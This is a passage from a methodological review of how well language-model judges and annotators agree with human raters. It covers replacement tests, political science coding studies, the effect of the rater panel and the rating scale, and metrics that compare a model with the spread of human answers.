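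Mistral has the highest figure for SummEval, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. One of the four qualities that people rated was consistency (whether a summary is faithful to the article), and 89% of the summaries got a 5 for it. Mistral also gave mostly 5s, so it often tied with the raters. Its average advantage probability on consistency was 0.87, against about 0.45 for the other models. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass. They suggest weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the rare low scores count as much as the 5s.

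Some of the failures on SummEval seem to have come from how the models used the scale. In repeated samples of 100 items, GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77 when the prompt included four scored examples. The examples brought the spread of its scores closer to the spread of people's scores.

### A successor test with models from 2026

The alt-test needs raters who have each labelled a good number of items, but crowd workers often label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three inventors of the alt-test, avoids this problem by ignoring who gave which label. The test draws three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then swaps one of the three for the model's label and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. The model passes if the results show clearly that the swap increases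 disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it must stay above 0.56 after the swap.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on up to 20 datasets each. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 12 of 20 datasets with that prompt and on 16 when the prompt included examples. Every model passed on the restaurant star ratings, and none passed on ratings of persuasiveness, hate speech or loneliness. The persuasiveness raters barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.31, but the loneliness raters had an alpha of 0.90, so the failures were not limited to datasets with low human agreement.

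The two tests often disagree, giving different verdicts in 26 of 94 cases on the datasets that suited both. For irony, nine models passed the new test and none passed the alt-test. For the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the new test and nine passed the alt-test. Nobody can say which test was right, because these tasks have no correct answers to check against. Anyone who claims that a model "can replace" human raters therefore needs to name the test, the allowance and the panel the model was tested against.

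Omar and colleagues also ran simulations with known right answers to check whether models pass when they should not. When the simulated people shared a tendency to make the same mistake, models that were less accurate than the people passed the alt-test 18% of the time and the new test 2% of the time. But when people's alpha was below 0.05, a model that labelled at random passed the new test in 62% to 92% of runs, because the people's labels were close to random too. The researchers recommend using the new test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

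### Fourteen political science studies coded again

Each replacement test covers one model on one task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for a general pattern across models and tasks. They took one yes/no question and 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The questions included whether a text discusses taxes and whether it contains moral rhetoric. Three people and 13 models labelled every text using the same written instructions (a codebook). The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

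Agreement among the three people ranged from an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues split the studies at an alpha of 0.4, which gave two groups of seven. The table leaves out Mistral 7B, which did worse than the other models.

| | Average alpha among the people | Average alpha between each model and the people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
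| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Most of the models seem to do slightly worse than people on the reliable tasks and better on the unreliable ones. The way the studies are grouped probably explains part of this. With only 100 texts, some studies are in the upper group because the three people happened to agree unusually often, and others are in the lower group because they happened to agree unusually rarely. This luck raises the human figure in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row, but affects the models' figures less.

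The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that people disagreed on. When two of the people agreed on a text, the models matched the third person 89% of the time on the more reliable tasks and 81% of the time on the less reliable ones. When the two disagreed, these rates fell to 66% and 65%. Some drop is inevitable, because nobody can reliably predict the third person's answer to a question that splits people. Disagreement among the models is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on any human label. On the more reliable tasks, the chance that two randomly picked models would disagree was about 8% for texts on which all three people agreed and 25% for texts that split them.

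Nakamura and colleagues improved agreement on one of the less reliable tasks, judging whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, by adding more explicit definitions and rules for mixed cases to the codebook. When everyone labelled the texts again, alpha among the human raters rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

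Each of the 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts from one study, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. The crowd workers also disagreed more on texts where the models or the three people had disagreed. The models agreed with the three people more than the crowd workers did, on both reliable and unreliable tasks.

### Are models and people equivalent?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and people are "observationally equivalent" at this work, and that a human label should not automatically take precedence when the two differ. The second point is well supported, because when people disagree about a text, a model that contradicts one of them is not necessarily wrong.

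The claim of equivalence is harder to accept, partly because the three coders were the paper's authors, all PhD students at Harvard. They knew what the study was testing, and they are a very narrow sample of attentive readers. They had training in political science but deliberately did no practice or calibration on the tasks, so that they would have no information the models lacked. This makes the comparison fair to the models, but it also makes the human standard easier to meet. The coders acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more closely. They also wrote the improved codebook, so they understood it as no other reader would, and they had seen the texts before. Some of the rise from 0.27 to 0.64 may come from this familiarity.

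GPT-5.5, one of the models in the study, helped draft the original codebooks from the published articles, which might have made them easier for models to follow. Nakamura and colleagues checked for several of these problems. They found similar results on three papers that had detailed codebooks of their own. They also compared their own labels with those of the original coders in three studies and outside specialists in two. They disagreed with these coders and specialists no more than they disagreed with one another.

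The models also agreed with each other more than the people did. On the less reliable tasks, two of the people gave different labels to about 25% of the texts, while the paper's averages imply that two randomly picked models differed on about 15%. This may be partly because several of the models come from the same companies. A researcher who replaced three people with three models would therefore underestimate how much people disagree about the texts.

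Similar averages are also not enough to establish equivalence, which requires showing that any difference, in either direction, is smaller than a stated margin. Omar and colleagues built a version of their test for this, in which a model fails if it makes the panel agree either too much or too little. This version needs a lot of data. In simulations of a model exactly as accurate as the people, it showed equivalence only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% of the time with 300. By that standard, 100 texts are far too few to show equivalence in any single study, although 14 studies together are more informative. The results do support the narrower claim that, on yes/no questions about political texts, models from 2025 and 2026 agreed with three careful but uncalibrated readers about as well as those readers agreed with one another.

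### Other kinds of task

JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, covers a wider range of judgements but older models. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, 2025) tested 11 models on it, and GPT-4o's ratings were among the closest to people's. The models did well on some tasks, such as judging whether a text follows instructions, but their results were inconsistent even within a single task. Results varied with the property being judged, the raters' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A judge that agrees with people about human writing may therefore not agree with them as well when it grades models' writing.

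*Judge's Verdict* reports more favourable results, with half of its 54 models, all available in 2025, passing both tests. But its raters compared each answer with a reference answer, which left them much less to decide for themselves. This probably helps explain why so many models passed, and it is a reason not to expect the same result on questions of taste.

The work in GDPval is much less clear-cut. OpenAI built this benchmark from real tasks in 44 occupations, such as making slide decks and spreadsheets. Experts in each occupation compare the finished work without being told who or what produced it, and each comparison takes them more than an hour on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make these comparisons instead. The systems being graded at the time included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The grading model agreed with the experts 66% of the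 time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader's 66% agreement as only 5% below the experts' 71%, but a grader could score higher than 71%. If experts always chose one of two pieces of work and agreed 71% of the time, a grader that always picked the more popular one would match a single expert between 71% and 82% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few tasks or spread over all of them. The grader could therefore be as much as 16 points below the best possible score. Guessing would be right half the time, so the difference between 66% and 71% is larger than it looks. They do not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts, and still recommend human comparison.

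### Equal agreement, unequal errors

A model that agrees with a panel just as often as a person does can still lead a study to a different conclusion. Suppose a panel labels 1,000 campaign speeches, 500 from each of two parties, and finds 200 from each party negative. A human coder and a model then label the same speeches, and each disagrees with the panel on 100.

| | Party A, negative speeches | Party B, negative speeches | Agreement with the panel | Cohen's kappa |
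|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 200 | 200 | | |
| Human coder | 200 | 200 | 90% | 0.79 |
| Model | 250 | 150 | 90% | 0.79 |

In each party, the coder misses 25 negative speeches and wrongly labels 25 others as negative, so the total number labelled negative is correct. The model wrongly labels 50 of party A's speeches as negative and misses 50 of party B's. A researcher using the coder's labels would find no difference between the parties, while one using the model's would find that party A is negative in 50% of its speeches and party B in 30%. The alt-test, like percent agreement and kappa, would give similar results for the coder and the model, because it counts how often each is close to the panel, regardless of which speeches they get wrong.

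Real results are similarly uneven, which a single verdict for each dataset would hide. In the skin-lesion dataset, all the models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In the dataset on support for queer youth, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the ten qualities, often ones that require understanding the person's situation.

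Agreement can also differ between groups of people. The conversational-safety dataset that Omar and colleagues used records the age, education, gender and race of its 123 raters. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool. When the researchers required a pass within each of 13 groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed, and the other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters. They failed narrowly, and a model tested on 13 groups is likely to fail in one of them by chance. But three failures in the same group are worth following up, and the pooled test did not reveal them.

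Checking for uneven errors within each group a study will compare, such as each party in the example, takes more human labels than one overall test because each group needs enough items of its own.

Disagreement between models is a cheaper warning sign to collect. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label every text, treating the texts they disagree on as possibly ambiguous, and having people check a random sample. The researcher then reports a range instead of one number. If 270 of 1,000 texts are clearly negative and another 100 are ambiguous, the share of negative texts lies between 27% and 37%. In its basic form, the method assumes that the labels on the unambiguous texts are correct. If every model made the same mistake about party A, the models would agree on those speeches, and the range would not include the right answer.

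## How the choice of raters and question changes the result

Each agreement score so far compares a model with one panel of raters who answered one form of the question. The same model can get a very different score with another panel or another form of the question.

SummEval, the collection of rated summaries on which every model failed the alt-test, has ratings from two panels. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each of its 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote from 100 news articles. Both panels scored coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The SummEval paper reports almost no correlation between the panels and uses only the experts' scores in its analysis. To test how the choice of panel affects the evaluation of a model judge, Narayanan compared one set of scores from the open model Qwen2.5 32B with each panel's scores separately.

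| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the rest of the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher would call this model a fairly good judge based on the experts' scores but useless based on the crowd's. Each crowd worker's scores predicted the others' well, so the workers were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did, so the low correlation was not due to the model being too weak a judge. Narayanan also tested smaller versions of the model, down to a sixty-fourth of its size. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd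 never exceeded 0.06.

### Why correcting for noise misses the problem

Experts and crowd workers are different populations of raters, so each panel has its own shared score (the T used to derive the ceiling). Correcting for noise gives an estimate of how well the model matches the T of whichever panel was used.

For coherence, the experts' average has a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd's has 0.83, which gives ceilings of 0.89 and 0.91 on the judge's correlation with each. Dividing by these ceilings raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03. A researcher who had only the crowd's ratings would see no reason in these figures to doubt the panel, and so would blame the judge for the low correlation.

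Narayanan's variance test checks whether a panel's scores differ between the things the benchmark compares, which here are the 16 systems. It uses a statistic called eta squared:

η² = Σ n(x̄ − m)² / Σ (x − m)²

Here x is the score of one summary, m is the average of all the scores, x̄ is the average for one system, and n is the number of summaries that system wrote. The numerator sums over systems and the denominator sums over summaries, so η² is the share of the variation in scores that lies between systems.

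Suppose two systems each summarise two articles. η² is the share of the variance in scores explained by which system wrote the summary. If a panel gives system A's summaries 4 and 5 and system B's 2 and 3, η² is 0.8. If another panel gives each system's summaries 2 and 4, η² is 0, because both systems average 3. The second panel's scores can't help anyone choose between the systems, even if the panel is perfectly reliable.

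On SummEval, the system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, and for about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores. Shuffling the system labels at random also gives about 1%. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with 6% by chance. Narayanan concludes that the crowd responded to properties that all the summaries of an article share.

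That explains only a small part of what the crowd workers agreed on. About 83% of the variation in their average scores was reliable, so at least two-thirds of it came from something about individual summaries that the crowd noticed and the experts did not. A mix-up in the data could also produce this pattern. If the crowd's ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article, the workers would still agree with each other and their scores would still depend on the article, but the scores would be unrelated to which system wrote the summary or how the experts rated it. Narayanan checked the copy of the data by recalculating the published alphas, but a mix-up like this would not change them. Correcting for noise would not reveal it either. SummEval also reports a correlation near zero, so the mistake would have to date from the original release. There is no direct evidence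 of a mix-up, but it is worth ruling out before theorizing about how crowds read summaries.

The study also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one wording of the prompt, and its panels followed different procedures. The experts rated twice, and the second time they could see one another's first scores, which helped raise their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The gap may come from the procedure as much as from expertise, and Narayanan warns against reading it as proof that crowd workers do poor work. Narayanan also cites a 2021 study of machine translation that found a similar gap. Professional translators and crowd workers ranked the systems substantially differently, but they too had followed different procedures.

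A bad panel can also pass the variance test, which checks whether a panel can tell systems apart without checking that it does so for the right reason. A panel that just preferred longer summaries would separate the systems well, because some systems write much longer ones than others.

### When a rater accepts more than one answer

The form of the question can change the result even when the raters stay the same. A rater may think that a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most tasks use forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer. They compare this with a response set, where the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable.

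A person and a model may accept the same answers but tend to choose differently when they must pick one. Suppose a panel and two judges label 100 comments, and everyone on the panel thinks alike.

| Comments | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmless | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 20 borderline | Accept both, pick "not toxic" | Accepts both, picks "toxic" | Not toxic |
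| 25 openly toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 5 toxic but politely worded | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |

With forced choice, judge A matches people on 80 of the 100 comments and judge B on 95, so judge B looks better. With response sets, judge A matches people on all 100 and judge B on only 75. Suppose a website wants a moderator to see every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, and there are 50 of these. Judge A, asked for every acceptable answer, would find all 50, while judge B would find 25.

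When raters are forced to choose one answer, adding more raters does not show whether they would also have accepted another. If 30% of a large panel picks "toxic", perhaps 30% of people think the comment is plainly toxic and the rest think it is plainly harmless. Or perhaps everybody accepts both answers and 30% happened to pick "toxic". The counts are the same in both cases, but a website might well treat the two comments differently.

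Raters also differ in which answers they accept. Guerdan and colleagues therefore record the share of raters who accept each answer and the share of repeated runs in which the AI judge accepts it, and average the squared differences between the two shares. Whoever uses the judge then sets a threshold, such as treating a comment as toxic if more than half of raters would accept that label.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each agreement statistic, it picked the highest-scoring judge and measured how well that judge filtered content and estimated how common a property is. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement, where raters choose a single answer, did as much as 31% worse than judges picked by response sets, where raters choose every answer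 they consider reasonable. In an example published with the paper's code, forced-choice agreement ranks the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

The experiments used response sets collected from the models, but the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers therefore assumed various rates at which someone who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. The models varied a lot in how often they accepted both answers, which makes it plausible that people and models differ too. Still, the 31% is the worst case over a range of assumptions, and studies that collect response sets from people would show how often the problem is that serious.

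Such studies could be small. Guerdan and colleagues estimate that about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to reconstruct the response sets for the rest of a dataset reasonably well. Marking every acceptable answer may even be easier than choosing one if there are only two or three options, but it probably takes longer if there are many. For some tasks, a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option serves the same purpose.

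### Changing the rating scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models give equivalent scores on different numerical scales. A rater with a settled opinion could convert a score from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale, especially if raters can use fractions. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order. The table gives the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the students' average score and the models' average score.

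| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

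Agreement over all the items was highest on the 0–5 scale, but only slightly higher than on 0–100. The 0–5 scale was not the best for every benchmark, and with 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the students was 0.816 and Mistral 7B's was 0.596.

The clearer finding is that a model can rate the same item differently when the scale changes. Li and colleagues calculated the agreement between each model's own scores on the three scales, this time using the full benchmarks. The average was about 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B scored only 0.48. A judge validated on one scale therefore needs another check before it is used on a different one, particularly for open-ended writing.

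The bottom row of the table also shows why a pooled figure can mislead. Agreement over all 150 items was 0.853, although it was below 0.6 on three of the six benchmarks. Some benchmarks contain many very high and very low scores, which account for most of the pooled variance.

### Experts with different standards

Experts may not share a single standard, even when they replace a crowd of raters. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. They had rated qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness in business proposals generated from patents.

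Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. Training the model separately on a few of each expert's scores raised the 2% to 29%, so much of the gap came from a way of scoring that the model could learn.

The experts' own explanations helped less. Lin and colleagues used model editing, which makes small targeted changes to a model, to add information about each expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to their professional background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Perhaps people cannot fully describe how they judge. Or, since the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, they may have described standards they had adopted in the meantime.

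Lin and colleagues conclude that experts can apply "different but still reasonable standards". This is likely for a quality such as innovativeness, where one investor may care about new technology and another about new uses for old technology. But the experiment showed only that some experts were harder to imitate than others, not that their standards were reasonable. The same result could also happen if those experts were less consistent or scored different proposals. When experts scored some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though none moved by more than a point. (All the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been very few repeat scores.) A better test would have experts read one another's reasons and say which scores they accept, much as annotators did for the toxic-comment dataset ToxiREX.

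Psychiatrists have disagreed even more. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists trained in the United States rated 360 AI responses about mental health after an extensive session to align their standards. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.087 and 0.295. If these figures describe single raters, even a perfect predictor would correlate with the average of all three at only 0.47 to 0.75. The researchers attribute the disagreement to different clinical frameworks and call it principled. This may be right, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

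### Raters from different cultures

People in the United States tend to consider convenience-store food low quality, while people in mainland China often see it as fresh and reliable. For *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) generated 626 images around such differences, half showing American food, clothing or buildings and half showing Chinese ones. Each image came with a question about how good or suitable something was. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

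Both panels were reliable, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.74, but their average ratings correlated at −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on a typical image. Both panels placed the images in the same culture, so the raters were not confused about what they were looking at. Lee and colleagues then had six models rate the images, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones.

| Images | Models' average error against American raters | Models' average error against Chinese raters |
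|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The models, including the American ones, appear to share Chinese tastes, but much of this apparent agreement arises because they rarely give low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of the models' ratings were a 1 or a 2, whereas the American panel's average was 2 or lower on 213 of the images. If Americans give a picture 1.5 and Chinese raters give it 3.5, a model that gives every picture a 3, regardless of what it shows, will look closer to the Chinese panel.

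Lee and colleagues think a cultural lean remains after allowing for the models' generosity. When told to answer as an American would, the models moved towards the American panel, but on Chinese images five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese panel. Generosity may explain this remaining gap as well, because the models were still too generous. Even with the most effective American prompts, they gave a 1 or a 2 only 22% to 27% of the time on the images that Americans had rated that low.

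The researchers also chose many of the images because they expected the panels to disagree, so the correlation of −0.12 shows that two reliable panels can hold opposite views, but not that they usually do.

On more ordinary material, raters' backgrounds have mattered much less. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models with individual raters in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness to test whether the models agreed more with raters of one gender, race or level of education. On a scale where 0.50 means no preference between two groups, all the results were between 0.46 and 0.55. Models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement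 with a rater far better than any fact about the rater did.

These results are reassuring about broad groups and average comments. They don't rule out larger differences on particular topics, because categories such as "white" and "non-white" combine people with very different views, and an average over thousands of comments can hide a few on which groups strongly disagree. Small differences between groups can depend on the form of the question. In the study of rating scales, the models agreed slightly more with the six men than with the six women on the 0–5 scale, but more with the women on the 0–10 scale. The men also agreed less with each other on the 0–10 scale, so the reversal may come from noise in their ratings.

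Studies that cover more cultures have found differences too, though the causes are harder to identify. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether an AI had misbehaved in short scenes, for example by stereotyping someone. They collected 1,860 labels covering 11 questions about what counts as misbehaviour. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one question, and on four questions the majority said yes in some countries and no in others. But a model had rewritten the scenes to suit each country, so people in different countries judged different texts. With five raters per country, one person could also change the majority.

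The model judges in that study agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with each other, as one would expect from noise alone. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated AI-generated illustrated stories. Five model judges had correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 with the Hausa raters, but none had a statistically significant correlation with the AmaXhosa raters after correction for multiple tests. Validating a judge with the Hausa raters alone would not have revealed this. Noise does not fully explain the difference, because the AmaXhosa raters agreed moderately well with one another (intraclass correlation of at least 0.60).

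### One expert standard or several

A single expert standard makes sense when somebody has the authority to set the rule. A law school decides what earns a pass, and a website decides which comments break its policy. If a crowd reads the policy differently, the website can reasonably treat that reading as wrong. Experts may also notice things that other people miss, as the communication experts did when they judged a supporter's words instead of the good intentions behind them. A single standard also produces a single ranking, which is the purpose of most benchmarks.

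Researchers who use experts' judgements as the standard should report who the experts were, why their standard is the right one for the task, what instructions they followed, and how well they agreed before any discussion. Quoting only the alpha from the SummEval experts' second round would make their standard seem more widely shared than it was. The result supports a claim about those experts, such as "the judge scores coherence much as these three people do", but not about people in general.

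For questions about how something affects people, such as whether a reply is kind or a meal looks appealing, no group has that authority. Merging the groups can then produce a standard that nobody holds. If American raters give an image 2 and Chinese raters give it 4, the average is 3. A judge that gives it a 3 matches the average exactly but is one point away from both groups. A company that serves both countries would need to know how closely the judge agrees with each group.

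Keeping several standards means reporting a separate score for each panel, with the panel's size and ceiling, and the correlation between the panels' averages. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results. This approach costs more, since each panel has to be large enough to give a reliable average. Somebody also still has to decide what to do when the judge suits one group and not another. (Lin and colleagues would go further and have models predict the spread of expert opinion.)

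Either approach is easier to check if researchers publish every rater's scores, labelled by panel, because readers can't recover individual scores from an average. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate model judges and found that only SummEval allowed a full comparison of two panels on the same items. Several of the others contained merged ratings or no longer recorded who gave them.

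## Comparing a model with the spread of human answers

When a dataset includes every rater's answer, researchers can compare a model with all the answers instead of a majority label or an average. If a model always gives the majority answer in the 70/30 example, its answers don't show that 30% of people would have chosen differently. Some researchers therefore want models to predict the share of people who would give each answer.

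Much of the argument for comparing a model with the spread of human answers comes from work on "human label variation", the subject of a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank. According to Inoshita's *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), Plank showed that this variation is widespread in language tasks and questioned evaluating models against a single correct label.

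People disagree even on tasks that sound like logic. In natural language inference, raters judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), two of four raters judged that "yeah i can believe that" implies "I agree with what you said", and the other two chose "neutral".

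In 2020, Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels per example for ChaosNLI, a set of inference examples that already had majority labels from a few raters. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports that the majority changed for 25% of the examples from one source and 32% from another. Nie and colleagues had picked examples that divided the first raters, so fewer majority labels would change on ordinary examples. But if people split 60/40, a panel of five will favour the less common answer 32% of the time, and a model that correctly predicted the wider majority would then be marked wrong.

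### Measuring the distance

Suppose that a share p of people choose an answer and a model gives it a share q. Three common measures compare the two spreads, with each sum running over all the possible answers:

- Total variation distance is ½ Σ|p − q|. It is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the spreads to match.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m), where m is the average of p and q. It is 0 bits for identical spreads and 1 bit for spreads with no answers in common.
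- Cross-entropy is −Σ p log₂ q. It is high when the model gives a low probability to answers that many people choose.

The table applies them to four models on one item that splits people 70/30.

| Model's split | Agreement with a random person | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.17 | Infinite |
| 90/10 | 66% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
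| 70/30 | 58% | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The model that puts all its probability on the majority answer has the highest agreement but is the furthest from the human spread on all three measures. The 50/50 model is much closer to the spread, although it has the lowest agreement. Which model is better depends on whether someone wants a single answer or a description of how people would answer.

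The 50/50 model may also be close to people only by luck. If it gives the same split on an item that divides people 95/5, it is 0.21 bits away from the human split, while the certain model is 0.03 bits away. A fair test therefore needs both contested and clear-cut items.

Cross-entropy is hard to interpret because a perfect prediction scores 0.88 here but would score differently on another item. Leonardelli and colleagues run a competition called Learning With Disagreements, which used cross-entropy in earlier editions. For 2025 they replaced it with measures that give a perfect match a score of 0. For unordered labels they used Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation.

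For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are. For example, five people rated the chatbot's reply about the missing present 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A model that always answers 4 and one that always answers 5 each match one person in five, so both have a total variation distance of 0.8. The Wasserstein distance is 1.0 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second, because 4 is closer than 5 to most of the ratings.

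### Getting a spread of answers from a model

A model judge usually returns one answer, so researchers need another way to get a spread of answers from it. They can ask it the same question many times and count the answers, read the probability it gives each label, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each label.

The first two methods measure how unsure the model is of its answer. For a model that answers without reasoning first, they give the same result if there are enough samples and the temperature, which controls randomness, is 1. Other temperatures change the spread without changing what the model has learned. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 will pick it 96% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 75% of the time at a temperature of 2.

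A model may also answer consistently when people are divided. Elangovan and colleagues sampled Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each of about 10,000 inference examples. On the examples where fewer than 80% of people agreed, alpha was 0.04 among people and 0.93 among the model's repeated answers. The sampling settings exaggerated this consistency by excluding unlikely answers, so any label with a probability above 0.8 came up every time.

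Asking a model for percentages instead means asking it how people would answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with drawing ten samples, using 120 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups. On randomly chosen items, the percentages were closer to the human spread in 92.5% of the pairs. But they predicted the majority label better in only 28%, so the better method may depend on whether the goal is to match the spread or predict the majority label.

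A model can also be well calibrated and still predict disagreement badly. A model is usually considered calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Suppose 60% of people choose a label and researchers treat it as correct. Ni and colleagues point out that a model with 100% confidence in that label has no calibration error, even though 40% of people chose differently. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) cites Baan and colleagues for the same objection.

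Several models can also provide a spread of answers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) first prompted models to imitate individual experts, but this produced little variation. Answers differed much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. On 825 utterances that experts had labelled, the majority vote of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate when the three disagreed. Disagreement between models therefore helps to find difficult items, but it doesn't show what share of people would choose each answer.

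### Pooling items with few ratings

With three ratings per item, the share of people who choose an answer can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Elangovan and colleagues therefore pool similar items in a measure called binned Jensen-Shannon divergence:

1. Group the items by their median human rating or, for unordered labels, by their most common human label.
2. In each group, pool all the human ratings and all the model's ratings, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two pools.
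3. Average the results, weighting each group by its number of items.

This measure keeps the variation among people, which a correlation with the median rating loses. Only the human ratings determine the groups, so the measure doesn't treat people and the model as interchangeable raters.

Comparing a model with the spread of human answers can rank judges differently from the usual agreement coefficients. When GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet judged 38 MT-Bench comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 had the higher alpha with the human majority, at 0.27 against Sonnet's 0.20. Yet Sonnet diverged less from the human answers, at 0.13 bits against GPT-4's 0.18. With so few comparisons, either difference could be due to chance.

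Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can hide errors on single items. Suppose that ten comments each split people 70/30 in favour of "toxic", and a model always labels the same seven toxic and the other three not toxic. Its pooled answers also split 70/30, so its divergence is 0, although its answers never vary on any comment and contradict the majority on three. The researchers recommend also reporting separate correlations for items on which people agree and items on which they disagree.

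They also recommend plotting the two pools. Of the three judges they tested on SummEval's coherence ratings, Mistral Large had the highest rank correlation with people's median ratings, at 0.56. The plot shows that it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

### Limits on predicting people's answers

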